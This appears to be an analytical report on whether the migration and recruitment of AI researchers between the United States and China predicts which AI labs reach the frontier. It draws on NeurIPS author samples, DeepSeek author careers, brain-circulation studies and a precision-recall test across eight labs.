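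China's net loss to migration hardly changed over the same six years, at 18% of the sample in 2019, 19% in 2022 and 17% in 2025. That figure alone would not have predicted that China's share of the researchers would almost quadruple, or that its labs would come within months of the frontier. The number trained and the number retained would have been better guides, at least in this case, though neither is enough alone. South Korea retained 77% of its researchers in 2025, more than China did, but its researchers had made up only 2% of the total in 2019 and 2022.

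The share of authors working in the United States fell, but there is no sign that their number fell. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, about 60% more of them worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, while the number in China more than tripled.

Retention matters more when fewer researchers move, and MacroPolo found that the share of the researchers working outside their country of origin fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. Carnegie attributes the latest rise in Chinese retention to jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Returnees from the United States probably added little to that rise, because most of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 were still in the United States six years later.

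### The 30-to-1 ratio

Carnegie also reports a ratio of 30 to 1 between the United States and China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. News outlets have misread this ratio. A summary in the Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, one in China "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one as a researcher who moved from the United States to China. Both suggest that hardly anyone moves from the United States to China.

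The ratio compares the number of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States to the number with American first degrees who work in China. Carnegie's heading calls it a balance of talent flows, which makes it easy to mistake for a measure of movement between the two countries.

The sizes of the two groups can be estimated. KrASIA cites an earlier finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations came from China. Carnegie says this share rose by four points, to about 42%. That would be roughly 1,480 people in the 2025 sample, and a thirtieth of them would be about 50.

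A Chinese researcher who goes home leaves the first group but doesn't join the second, so the ratio barely reflects returns. Suppose that 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and 50 American-origin researchers work in China. If 200 of the 1,500 go home in a year and 100 new ones arrive, twice as many people have moved to China as from it, but the ratio only falls from 30:1 to 28:1.

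The fall from 46 to 30 could also be partly due to chance. If the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 sample, it would have included only two or three American-origin researchers in China, and one more would have lowered the ratio substantially.

### The 60% of authors outside the sample

If Carnegie had picked its 10,280 authors at random, China's share would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, compared with two or three for the 2019 figure. But the sample may not be random, because Stan describes the authors as people with full career histories, from first degree to current employer. If researchers in some countries or companies fill in their profiles less often, they would be underrepresented even in a larger sample.

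China led the United States by 6.4 points in the sample, but the two countries would be level if the United States led by just over four points among the missing 60% of authors. That seems plausible. The rise in China's share since 2022 is much less doubtful, because its overall share would be back at 27% only if 18% of the missing authors worked there.

One comparison suggests that the missing authors differ from those in Carnegie's sample. AI World, a project affiliated with a European think tank, analysed the institutions on all the accepted papers. It ranks Tsinghua University first, Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA. Carnegie's ranking of workplaces, as reported by Stan, puts Peking University first, Tsinghua second and the South Korean university KAIST third. The two projects may just group institutions differently. But if Google's staff are less likely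 to give a full career history, Carnegie's sample contains too few people from a frontier lab and probably too few in the United States.

The Economist's 2026 count, a second check, found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. 凤凰网 gives the 2025 figure as 51% and adds that nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities were Chinese. Tsinghua had trained 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American university.

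The Economist's 51% is six points below Carnegie's 57%. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance in samples of this size, so The Economist and Carnegie probably differed in which researchers they could trace or how they defined a start in China. The Economist's 2019 figure is identical to MacroPolo's and may come from it. If so, only the 2025 figure is an independent check, but it still supports a steep rise.

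### Degrees, students and unequal authors

A person's first degree is easy to find and never changes, but its country is an imperfect stand-in for nationality. A Chinese citizen who takes a first degree at an American university and then goes home counts as an American working in China. Some of the roughly 50 people on the smaller side of the 30-to-1 ratio may well be such returnees. Similarly, a foreign student who takes a first degree in Beijing counts as Chinese.

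The treatment of students could matter more. For 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang counted doctoral students in the same way as people with jobs. If the 2025 edition does so too, part of the rise in retention may come from the growing number of young authors. The website *China AI Atlas* points out that recent graduating classes are very large and that many of these graduates have yet to decide whether to stay abroad or return. Students in China may also leave later.

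As an invented example of how large this effect could be, suppose that among people with Chinese first degrees, 90% of students are in China, compared with 50% of established researchers.

| Invented example | Students' share of the group | Overall retention |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier edition | 20% | 58% |
| Later edition | 50% | 70% |

Retention rises by 12 points, the same as the real increase, although neither students nor established researchers have become more likely to be in China. Publishing separate rates for each group would show how much of the real increase comes from a change in the mix of the two groups.

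The tracker also gives every author equal weight. Someone who ran a few experiments counts as much as the person who had the idea, and a paper with ten authors can add five times as many people to the total as a paper with two. If Chinese teams list more authors per paper, China's share goes up even if they do no more research.

China's position also depends on how select the group is. For 2022, MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as the top 20% of AI researchers and picked out a more elite 2%. China had trained 47% of the larger group and the United States 18%. In what seems to be the elite group, China had trained 26% and the United States 28%, and the United States was by far the most common workplace, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). Among active AI researchers more broadly, the data company Digital Science counts 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, as 凤凰网 reports.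 China's lead is therefore more than three to one in the widest group, much smaller among NeurIPS authors in 2025, and absent in the elite group of 2022.

NeurIPS had 25,677 authors in 2025, a large group to call the "Navy Seals" of the field, as Carnegie does. Some AI researchers also publish mainly at other conferences, on computer vision, language or robotics, so a country that is strong in those fields may look weaker in NeurIPS counts than it is. Using the same conference each time does make the editions easier to compare.

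### Conference authors and frontier staff

A forecaster's biggest assumption is that people who publish at NeurIPS resemble the people who build frontier models. Contributor lists from the labs allow a rough test. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. About 42% of NeurIPS authors in the United States had a first degree from a Chinese university, and counting later degrees could only increase that share. But on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab, 50% were from China.

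These sources don't all measure the same thing, and a leaked list is weak evidence. But a range of 15% to 50% is wide enough to show that a national average is a poor guide to a particular lab. OpenAI may hire more engineers without doctorates, and the tracker, like other publication records, misses staff who don't publish.

Conference papers also cover work that has little to do with frontier models, such as theory and ways to make small models cheaper to run. A country can have thousands of good researchers in these areas but no company able to pay for a frontier training run. The tracker probably works best as a measure of how many people a future lab could recruit.

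### The people behind DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek names everyone who worked on its main models, so researchers can study the staff of a lab near the frontier. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that groups papers into author profiles, for the 223 people listed as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. They treated the institutions on each profile as that person's career. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published their update, which added two papers and used a stricter rule for whom to include.

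| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| At least one American affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had apparently never studied or worked outside China. The percentages exclude authors without a known affiliation, who made up 10% of the total in 2025 and 24% in 2026. The true share in 2026 could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if none of the excluded authors had studied and worked only in China, to 65%, if all of them had. It is probably closer to 65%, because the ten people with a profile but no institution in 2025 averaged only four publications each and were probably junior staff.

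Most of those who had been to the United States had not stayed long. In 2025, 31 of the 49 had an American affiliation for only one year, which could be a research visit or a single paper with an American address. Of the 65 American institutions on their profiles, only Google develops frontier models, and only one author had an affiliation there. If the records are right, DeepSeek got close to the frontier with almost nobody who had worked for an American frontier lab. This is evidence against the idea that a new lab needs such recruits, although OpenAlex would miss anyone who worked at a lab without publishing.

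#### Mistaken identities

Some of the profiles seem to belong to other people. The American institutions include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, ORCID, and the copyright organisation Creative Commons. A few AI researchers work with hospitals, but OpenAlex listed the children's hospital as a current affiliation of someone who was supposedly building language models in China. Zegart and Johnston also describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States. Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and made his career in China, so those moves were apparently made by one or more other people with the same name.

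OpenAlex users have found the same problem elsewhere. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) describes a profile that seems to combine an author with a biomedical researcher. Matching by name is especially risky for Chinese researchers, because many of their names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

The update also gives reason for caution about OpenAlex's affiliation data. In 2025, 31 people appeared on all five DeepSeek papers, and in 2026, 31 appeared on all seven. These should be the same people, since anyone on all seven is also on the first five. In 2025, OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of them, and 14 of the 28 had only Chinese ones. A year later, only ten of the 31 did. At least four people had therefore gained a foreign affiliation, either through new work abroad while they were contributing to DeepSeek's papers or, more likely, because OpenAlex had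 changed their profiles.

False matches and gaps bias the results in opposite directions. If OpenAlex merges the profile of a DeepSeek engineer who never left China with that of a namesake in Ohio, the engineer appears to have returned from the United States. A real stay abroad can be missed if OpenAlex splits someone's profile or if the stay produced no papers, which would be common for master's students. Nobody knows which kind of error is larger, so the 53.5% could be too high or too low.

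The mergers could distort a second finding. Zegart and Johnston report that the authors with American affiliations are the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations each in 2026. When the catalogue merges an author with a well-published American namesake, the author's record gains both an American affiliation and the namesake's citations. Some of the link between American affiliation and citations may therefore come from errors in the catalogue.

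Testing the catalogue would require people to check profiles by hand. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) describes a faster approach. A language model with a search engine assigns papers to 100 scholars in each country and field, and the results are compared with the catalogue's profiles. DeepSeek's list is short enough for a researcher to check all 356 names against theses, personal websites and company pages. Zegart and Johnston's main conclusion, that China can train most of a strong lab's staff itself, would probably still hold after such a check, but the numbers on returnees might change a good deal.

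#### Experience, roles and timing

Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in early 2025, compared with a median of 338 for the 265 people listed on OpenAI's o1 report. By 2026 DeepSeek's median had risen to 681, partly because so many other researchers had cited the company's 2025 papers. Citations counted after a success are therefore a poor measure of a team's prior experience, and a forecaster would need counts from before the model's release.

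The author lists also include people who did no research. DeepSeek's V3 report has 197 authors, 148 of whom worked only in research and engineering. Most of the rest labelled data or worked in business and compliance. The report on DeepSeek's R1 model names 18 core contributors among its 194 authors. The careers of those 18 are likely to be more useful for tracing know-how than the average for all 194.

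One advantage of model reports over a three-yearly count of conference authors is that a lab may publish several before it gets near the frontier. DeepSeek published its first paper in January 2024, a year before R1, with 86 authors whose careers an analyst could have looked up at the time. But the result would have been hard to interpret because nobody had comparable figures for other Chinese labs. If a quarter of the staff at less successful labs had also spent time in the United States, that experience would not have distinguished DeepSeek from them. A fair test would take every Chinese lab that published a model report in early 2024, check the authors' careers by hand, and compare the labs that later came close to the frontier with those that did not.

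## Brain circulation: return migration and ties that outlast a move

AnnaLee Saxenian argued in *Brain Circulation* (2002) that skilled migration increasingly benefits both the sending and receiving countries. Some emigrants go home with what they have learned, and others stay abroad but connect companies in the two countries. Counts of the researchers a country has gained or lost reflect an older view of migration as a brain drain, in which the receiving country gains whatever the sending country loses when its scientists and engineers go abroad.

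### Taiwan, India and China

Saxenian, who studies regional economies at the University of California, Berkeley, often uses the example of Miin Wu. Wu left Taiwan in the early 1970s, earned a doctorate at Stanford and worked for more than a decade at Intel and other chip companies. In 1989 he founded the chipmaker Macronix in Taiwan, bringing 30 senior engineers with him from Silicon Valley, mostly former classmates and friends (Saxenian, 2001). Macronix later had a design centre in Silicon Valley, where Wu regularly recruited managers. A migration record would show 31 people moving to Taiwan, but not that Wu brought the other 30.

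People who never moved back also helped. Engineers known as "astronauts" flew between California and Taiwan once or twice a month, and some who stayed in California advised Taiwanese companies on product development. Acer and other Taiwanese computer makers got their first contracts for IBM-compatible machines from Chinese entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley.

Most of Taiwan's returnees came home after its industry had begun to grow, and Saxenian's yearly figures show how far that growth preceded their return.

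| Year | Returnees to Taiwan | Information technology production in Taiwan |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1981 | 937 | $0.1 billion |
| 1984 | 1,329 | $1.0 billion |
| 1988 | 2,296 | $5.2 billion |
| 1991 | 3,264 | $6.9 billion |
| 1994 | 6,510 | $11.6 billion |
| 1997 | 2,526 | $18.9 billion |

Between 1981 and 1988, production grew about fiftyfold, while the annual number of returnees slightly more than doubled. The largest wave came in the early 1990s, so a forecaster who waited for it would have missed the industry's fastest growth. After 1994, returns fell by more than half, but production kept rising. A few early returnees, such as Morris Chang, who pioneered contract chipmaking at TSMC, may still have been essential, but annual totals can't show that. Saxenian concludes that emigrants tend to return permanently only once opportunities at home are at least as good as those abroad.

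India had many emigrant engineers but few returnees. By 2000, Indian engineers ran 972 technology companies in Silicon Valley, yet residents of Bangalore reported only "a trickle" of people coming back permanently. Indians in senior posts at American companies persuaded their employers to send programming work to India, and software exports reached $4 billion by 2000, mostly from low-value services. Unreliable electricity, poor telecommunications and bureaucracy discouraged engineers from returning, but would have held back advanced companies anyway. India's experience therefore doesn't establish that returnees bring new capability that ties alone do not.

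Investment drew the most experienced engineers to China. A wave of them began arriving from Silicon Valley and Taiwan in 2000, as investors put more than $1.5 billion into each of two new Shanghai chipmakers, including SMIC.

### Measuring knowledge that flows back

Case histories show that former colleagues stay in touch, but not how much knowledge passes between them. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) estimated this from patent citations in *Gone but not forgotten*. They found that after an inventor moved away, about 50% more knowledge flowed back to the old location than would be expected if the inventor had never lived there. Institutional links accounted for a large part of this, so some of the effect may come from organisations with a presence in both places rather than friendships.

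A firm that hires an engineer gains both the engineer's skills and contacts, so it is hard to tell which matters. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* describes semiconductor firms that learned from rivals after losing employees to them. These firms are better evidence that contacts matter, because they had lost the employees' skills.

Contacts are still a poor substitute for having the person there. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat studied 9,483 elite life scientists and tracked citations to work they had published or patented before moving. Scientists at the old location cited a mover's earlier papers almost as often as before the move, but citations between papers and patents fell, and citations between patents fell most.

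The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. People in a place that an inventor has left learn more from that inventor than people in a place where the inventor never lived, but less than they would if the inventor had stayed. If AI is similar, a lab that loses a researcher can keep using the methods that person published, but will find it harder to keep up with knowledge closer to a product.

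In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, Kerr (2008) examined whether emigrants' ties to their home countries help those countries. Kerr estimated inventors' ethnicity from their names on American patents and found that knowledge spread abroad through ethnic networks. When a country's scientific integration with the United States was 10% stronger, its manufacturing output was 1% to 3% higher. Because industrial growth at home could itself strengthen a country's links with the United States, Kerr also used changes in American immigration quotas, which altered the number of arrivals for reasons unrelated to industry in their home countries.

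An inventor's name can't show whether they emigrated last year or their family left generations ago. Manufacturing output is also a much broader measure than the ability to make the most advanced product. Kerr's results are good evidence that emigrants help their countries of origin catch up in general, but they don't show which country will reach the frontier of a particular technology.

### AI researchers between the United States and China

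*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of such ties in AI. It used the catalogue Microsoft Academic Graph and counted people as AI scientists if they had written at least three papers, most of them about AI. This gave 362,929 scientists and about 5.4 million papers from 2000 to 2021. The study inferred moves from changes of address, but excluded anyone with addresses in both countries at once and anyone who moved before publishing, which would leave out many students.

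The United States was the largest source of AI scientists moving to China, and China was the largest source of those moving to the United States. Both flows grew over the period. The scientists China attracted were more experienced and more highly cited than those the United States attracted. Judging by their names, 96% of those who moved from the United States to China had Asian ancestry. Many were presumably going home, although a name doesn't show where someone grew up.

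AlShebli and colleagues then compared scientists who had moved between the two countries with scientists in the destination country who had not made that move. They matched the two groups on career length, output in the year of the move and citations up to that year.

| Scientists now based in | Collaborate with | Moved from the other country | Matched scientists who did not |
|---|---|---:|---:|
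| China | US-based co-authors | 54.5% | 2.8% |
| United States | China-based co-authors | 42.2% | 1.5% |

Movers to China were about 20 times as likely as the comparison group to collaborate with the other country, and movers to the United States about 29 times. These ratios probably exaggerate how much new collaboration a move creates. The groups were not matched on earlier co-authors, and someone who has worked in America tends to have more American colleagues. Some papers published soon after a move must also come from work begun before it. A stricter test would compare movers with people who had as many co-authors in the other country but had never worked there.

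Among scientists who moved from the United States to China, the share collaborating with the United States fell from 57% to about 36% over the decade after the move. Among those who moved from China to the United States, the share collaborating with China rose from 45% to 51%. A Chinese scientist who settles in the United States may therefore be a more lasting link between the two countries than one who goes home.

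Hannas, Chang and Chou argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that a scientist's return may not be in China's best interest, because China can also benefit from Chinese scientists working abroad. That argument fits university research better than frontier AI. Frontier lab employees usually can't write papers with outsiders about how their lab's latest model was trained, so their knowledge may reach another country only if they move.

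**Effect on citations.** AlShebli and colleagues also tested whether papers by joint Chinese and American teams were cited more in their first two years. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the lab, and compared papers that matched on year, team size and the last author's institution. Papers led from China received more citations throughout the period if they had an American co-author. Papers led from the United States with a Chinese co-author had no citation advantage in the first decade, but had a clear one in the last five years.

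The advantage remained when AlShebli and colleagues compared papers by the same last author, and when they left out citations from the lead author's own country. Lab heads may still choose their most promising projects for work with foreign partners, which would produce the same pattern. Chinese papers did even better with co-authors from India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with American ones. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and citations are at best an indirect measure of whether a country can build a frontier model.

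### China's programmes to bring scientists back

China's education ministry recorded 535,600 people returning from study abroad in 2025, according to the Hangzhou government (2026). Of the 7.43 million who finished their studies abroad between 1978 and 2024, 87% had returned. But most Chinese graduates with American doctorates in science and engineering stay in the United States. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that in the early 2000s more than nine in ten were still there after five years, and that the figure for recent graduates is about 83%. National totals of returning students are therefore very weak evidence about the researchers who matter most for frontier AI.

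In 2011 the Chinese government launched the Young Thousand Talents programme to attract early-career scientists from overseas. It offered a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan and start-up grants of 1 million to 3 million yuan. Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* describes a survey of people approached for the first four cohorts, which included 339 who accepted and 73 who declined and stayed abroad. According to the article, the programme recruited good scientists but generally not the very best.

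Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that scientists who accepted the award afterwards had 27% higher output than scientists overseas with Chinese surnames. They also published more papers as last author, so many were now running their own teams. This comparison can't separate the effect of returning from the effect of the money and staff that came with the award.

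Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, tried to separate them by comparing 1,563 recruits with two other groups. For each recruit, they found scientists in the same field with similar career lengths, publications and citations, then weighted them so that their combined record tracked the recruit's year by year up to the move. The table shows how much better the recruits did afterwards.

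| Comparison group | Extra papers a year | Extra citations a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moved to China without the award | 0.9 | 18% |
| Did not change country | 2.1 | 34% |

Everyone in the first comparison moved to China, so the difference of 0.9 papers reflects the award, or whatever promise the selectors saw in the winners, rather than migration. The larger difference in the second comparison suggests that moving helped too. But the two comparisons include different recruits, so subtracting one difference from the other would give only a rough estimate of the effect of moving.

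Huang and colleagues could match only 555 recruits to people with similar publication records who had moved without the award. They take this as a sign that many recruits were too strong to have a close match. If so, the estimate leaves out many of the exceptional people a forecaster most wants to know about.

They also found that scientists who changed more of their collaborators after moving were more successful. This seems to contradict the idea that returnees are valuable because of their old ties, but people who publish more also tend to gain more new co-authors.

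Returnees may matter more for their effect on others. The Stanford brief summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou on elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Ru and colleagues studied local scientists who already had co-authors abroad before first working with a returnee, to separate what returnees contribute from the general benefits of international work. A score based on the local scientists' citations rose by about 8% in the year of the first joint paper and by about 15% three years later.

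Ru and colleagues also link one additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17% improvement among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. This is harder to accept as an effect of the returnee alone, because at that rate ten returnees would add 170% even without compounding, and a university that can attract returnees is probably also buying equipment and hiring other good staff.

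The gains varied by field. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs. The study doesn't cover AI, so it doesn't show which pattern AI researchers would follow.

### One hundred researchers, six years later

The most direct evidence on return migration in AI is Carnegie's follow-up of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in its NeurIPS 2019 sample. Sheehan and Zhuang found that by late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

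This is a low rate of return, equivalent to fewer than 2% of the group going to China each year. With a sample of 100, the margin of error around the 10% who returned runs from about 5% to 18%. Returns may have increased since then. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists in various fields had left American posts for China so far that year.

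The ten who went to China included five professors at leading universities, two people in senior positions at large technology companies and two start-up founders, one of whom was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI.

**Few returned, so migration matters little.** Returns at this rate can't explain the rise in China's share of NeurIPS authors, and most DeepSeek authors with known affiliations seem never to have worked or studied abroad. Udesky (2026) reports in *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* that foreign training is also becoming less common among China's leading scientists in general.

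**One returnee can matter more than dozens of researchers who stay abroad.** On this view, Yang's return matters more than the total of ten returnees. Had he stayed in Pittsburgh, Sheehan and Zhuang would have counted nine, and Moonshot would probably not exist.

Both readings are reasonable, depending on whether the forecast is about labs or countries. Yang's return was probably decisive for Moonshot, but it changed little for China, because DeepSeek and Z.ai also came within months of the frontier and the country would have had strong labs without him. In a country with only one serious attempt at a frontier model, a single returnee could determine whether the lab, and therefore the country, gets close to the frontier.

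Yang's return could matter so much partly because China already had enough engineers for him to hire. Moonshot had a team of about 300 when it released Kimi K3, according to 凤凰网's *苹果、谷歌都没留住月之暗面创始人，英媒：为什么美国正在失去中国AI人才？* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* commentary.

A head count still has some value even if only rare individuals matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten returnees has a 1% chance of founding a frontier lab. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%, and with twenty returnees it rises to 18%. Now suppose that one of the ten has a 20% chance and the other nine have 0.5% each. The chance of at least one success is then 24%, but if the exceptional person stays abroad, it falls to 4% while the head count drops only from ten to nine. How much a forecast can improve on a head count therefore depends on whether anyone can recognise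 that person in advance.

### Could anyone have picked out Yang Zhilin?

Sources disagree about when Yang went back. Sheehan and Zhuang say he returned in 2023 to found Moonshot. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) says he returned after finishing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, gave a similar account to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*专访杨植麟美国博导*, 2026). The earlier date seems more likely.

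If it is right, the best-known return in the follow-up happened at about the time the sample was taken. Yang probably counted as a researcher in the United States because his paper still listed his university address there. The lead time would also be longer, since Kimi K3 came out three years after Moonshot was founded but about seven years after Yang left America. A forecaster who had set a five-year limit would have counted his return as a false alarm.

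It was already clear in 2019 that Yang was unusually good. He had graduated first in his class at Tsinghua and finished his doctorate in four years, when it usually takes six. He had interned at Google and Meta and played a central part in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two influential language-model projects. Each project's paper has since passed 20,000 citations, but an analyst in 2019 would have had far fewer to go on.

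Yang's return was fairly easy to predict. He had co-founded a company in China, Recurrent AI, in 2016, while still a student. Salakhutdinov told the newspaper that Yang never looked for a job after his doctorate and wanted to return to run the company. When an Apple executive asked about hiring Yang, Salakhutdinov said Yang had already decided to go back. The executive replied that Apple also had an office in Beijing, but Yang preferred his own company.

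It was much harder to foresee what Yang would build. Recurrent AI sold AI services to businesses, and ChatGPT was still three years away. Even Salakhutdinov, who knew Yang's work better than any outside analyst could, was surprised by the choice, urged him to reconsider and would have preferred him to become a professor. Someone who had identified Yang as a brilliant language researcher about to return would still have had little reason to expect him to build a frontier lab.

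Prediction was easier by 2023. ChatGPT had shown that large language models could be a business, and Yang, a specialist in the field, was starting a company to build them. The useful signal by then was the company's founding, which came about four years after he had moved.

Looking back from Yang's success also leaves out people with similar records who did something else. Salakhutdinov mentions a former master's student, Jimmy Ba, who co-founded xAI in the United States, another who started a robotics company, and several who became professors. A fair test would start with everyone who had published leading work on language models by 2019 and had a company or a job waiting in China. An analyst would estimate each person's probability of building a strong lab, then check years later how many had done so.

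## Did recruitment foretell which labs reached the frontier?

Researchers from leading AI labs founded or co-founded Anthropic, Mistral AI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta rebuilt its AI research around such people in 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI came close to the frontier with very few of them. These eight labs give a rough idea of how well a forecaster would have done by predicting that labs that recruited from leading labs would reach the frontier. They can't prove that this method works, because they are all well known and were chosen after their results were known.

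### Where the eight labs stood in September 2026

The table uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, had the highest score, 162.48. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a gap in points converts into months as follows:

months behind = 12 × (162.48 − lab's best score) / 14

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.33. The gap is 5.15 points, or about 4.4 months.

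| Lab | Founded or rebuilt | Early recruits from leading labs | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Seven founders from OpenAI | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Few | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| xAI | 2023 | Most of Elon Musk's 11 co-founders | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Almost none | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
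| Meta | 2025 | More than 20 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Several leaders of OpenAI's post-training | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Three founders from Google DeepMind and Meta | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |
| SSI | 2024 | OpenAI's former chief scientist and a colleague | None released | – | – |

The order in the middle of the table is uncertain because Epoch AI recalculates scores as new results come in. Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 154.6 in the August data but 152.6 in the September data, a difference that corresponds to nearly two months.

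The labs also had very different resources. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first year and was spending billions of dollars a year on compute by 2025. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Meta trained its newest models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*).

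The other three labs built by recruits had fewer resources. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025, and Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. But $5 billion of that came only in July 2026, from Nvidia, in a deal that both companies say will increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Before then, SSI relied mainly on Google's chips, The Decoder reported.

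Among the six labs built by recruits, the three with the most compute were also the closest to the frontier. Compute explains the results of the other two labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot, less well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about a seventh of the compute used for GPT-5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about an eleventh. The April version of V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score, though it came out more than eight months later.

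### Precision and recall

Here, a lab has the signal if people who had worked at leading labs founded it or led its rebuilding. In the next table, a lab counts as having reached the frontier if it was no more than seven months behind on 1 September.

| | Within seven months | Further behind, or no model | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Built by recruits from leading labs | Anthropic, xAI, Meta | Thinking Machines, Mistral, SSI | 6 |
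| Few such recruits | DeepSeek, Moonshot | – | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Three of the six labs with the recruitment signal reached the frontier, so precision was 50%. Five labs reached the frontier in total, so recall was 60%. With only six labs showing the signal, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

Five of the eight labs succeeded, so the base rate of 63% is higher than the signal's precision of 50%. This comparison understates the signal's value because DeepSeek and Moonshot are on the list only because they succeeded, while the list includes no lab that lacked experienced recruits and failed, although there must be many. Adding ten such labs would not change precision or recall, since neither measure counts them, but it would cut the base rate to 28%, well below the signal's precision.

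A fairer test would start from a list of labs drawn up before the results were known. Epoch AI's data include 16 companies and institutes that released a language model in 2023, among them Cerebras, Salesforce, Stability AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Six of the 16 were within seven months of the frontier in September 2026, a base rate of 38%: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. An analyst could look up who worked at each of the 16 at the end of 2023 before comparing the labs' later models. But such a list misses newcomers, here xAI and Moonshot, which had no model in the data until later.

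**Changing the threshold.** The results depend heavily on how far behind a lab may be.

| Maximum lag | Labs that qualify | Precision | Recall | Base rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | Anthropic | 17% | 100% | 13% |
| 6 months | Also Moonshot and xAI | 33% | 67% | 38% |
| 7 months | Also DeepSeek and Meta | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| 12 months | Also Thinking Machines | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| 18 months | Also Mistral | 83% | 71% | 88% |

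Precision rises from 17% to 83% with no change in who hired whom. Moving the limit from six months to seven adds two labs, both of which meet the new limit by less than the margin of error.

The results also depend on the disputed question of whether Yang Zhilin's internships at Google and Meta count as recruitment from a leading lab. If they do, recall at seven months rises from 60% to 80%, and precision from 50% to 57%.

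In July 2024, 15 months after Mistral's founding, Mistral Large 2 was 2.5 points behind the best model. The top score was then rising by only about six points a year, so Mistral was around five months behind. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that Mistral would be near the frontier would have been right in 2024 but badly wrong by 2026, when it was 17 months behind.

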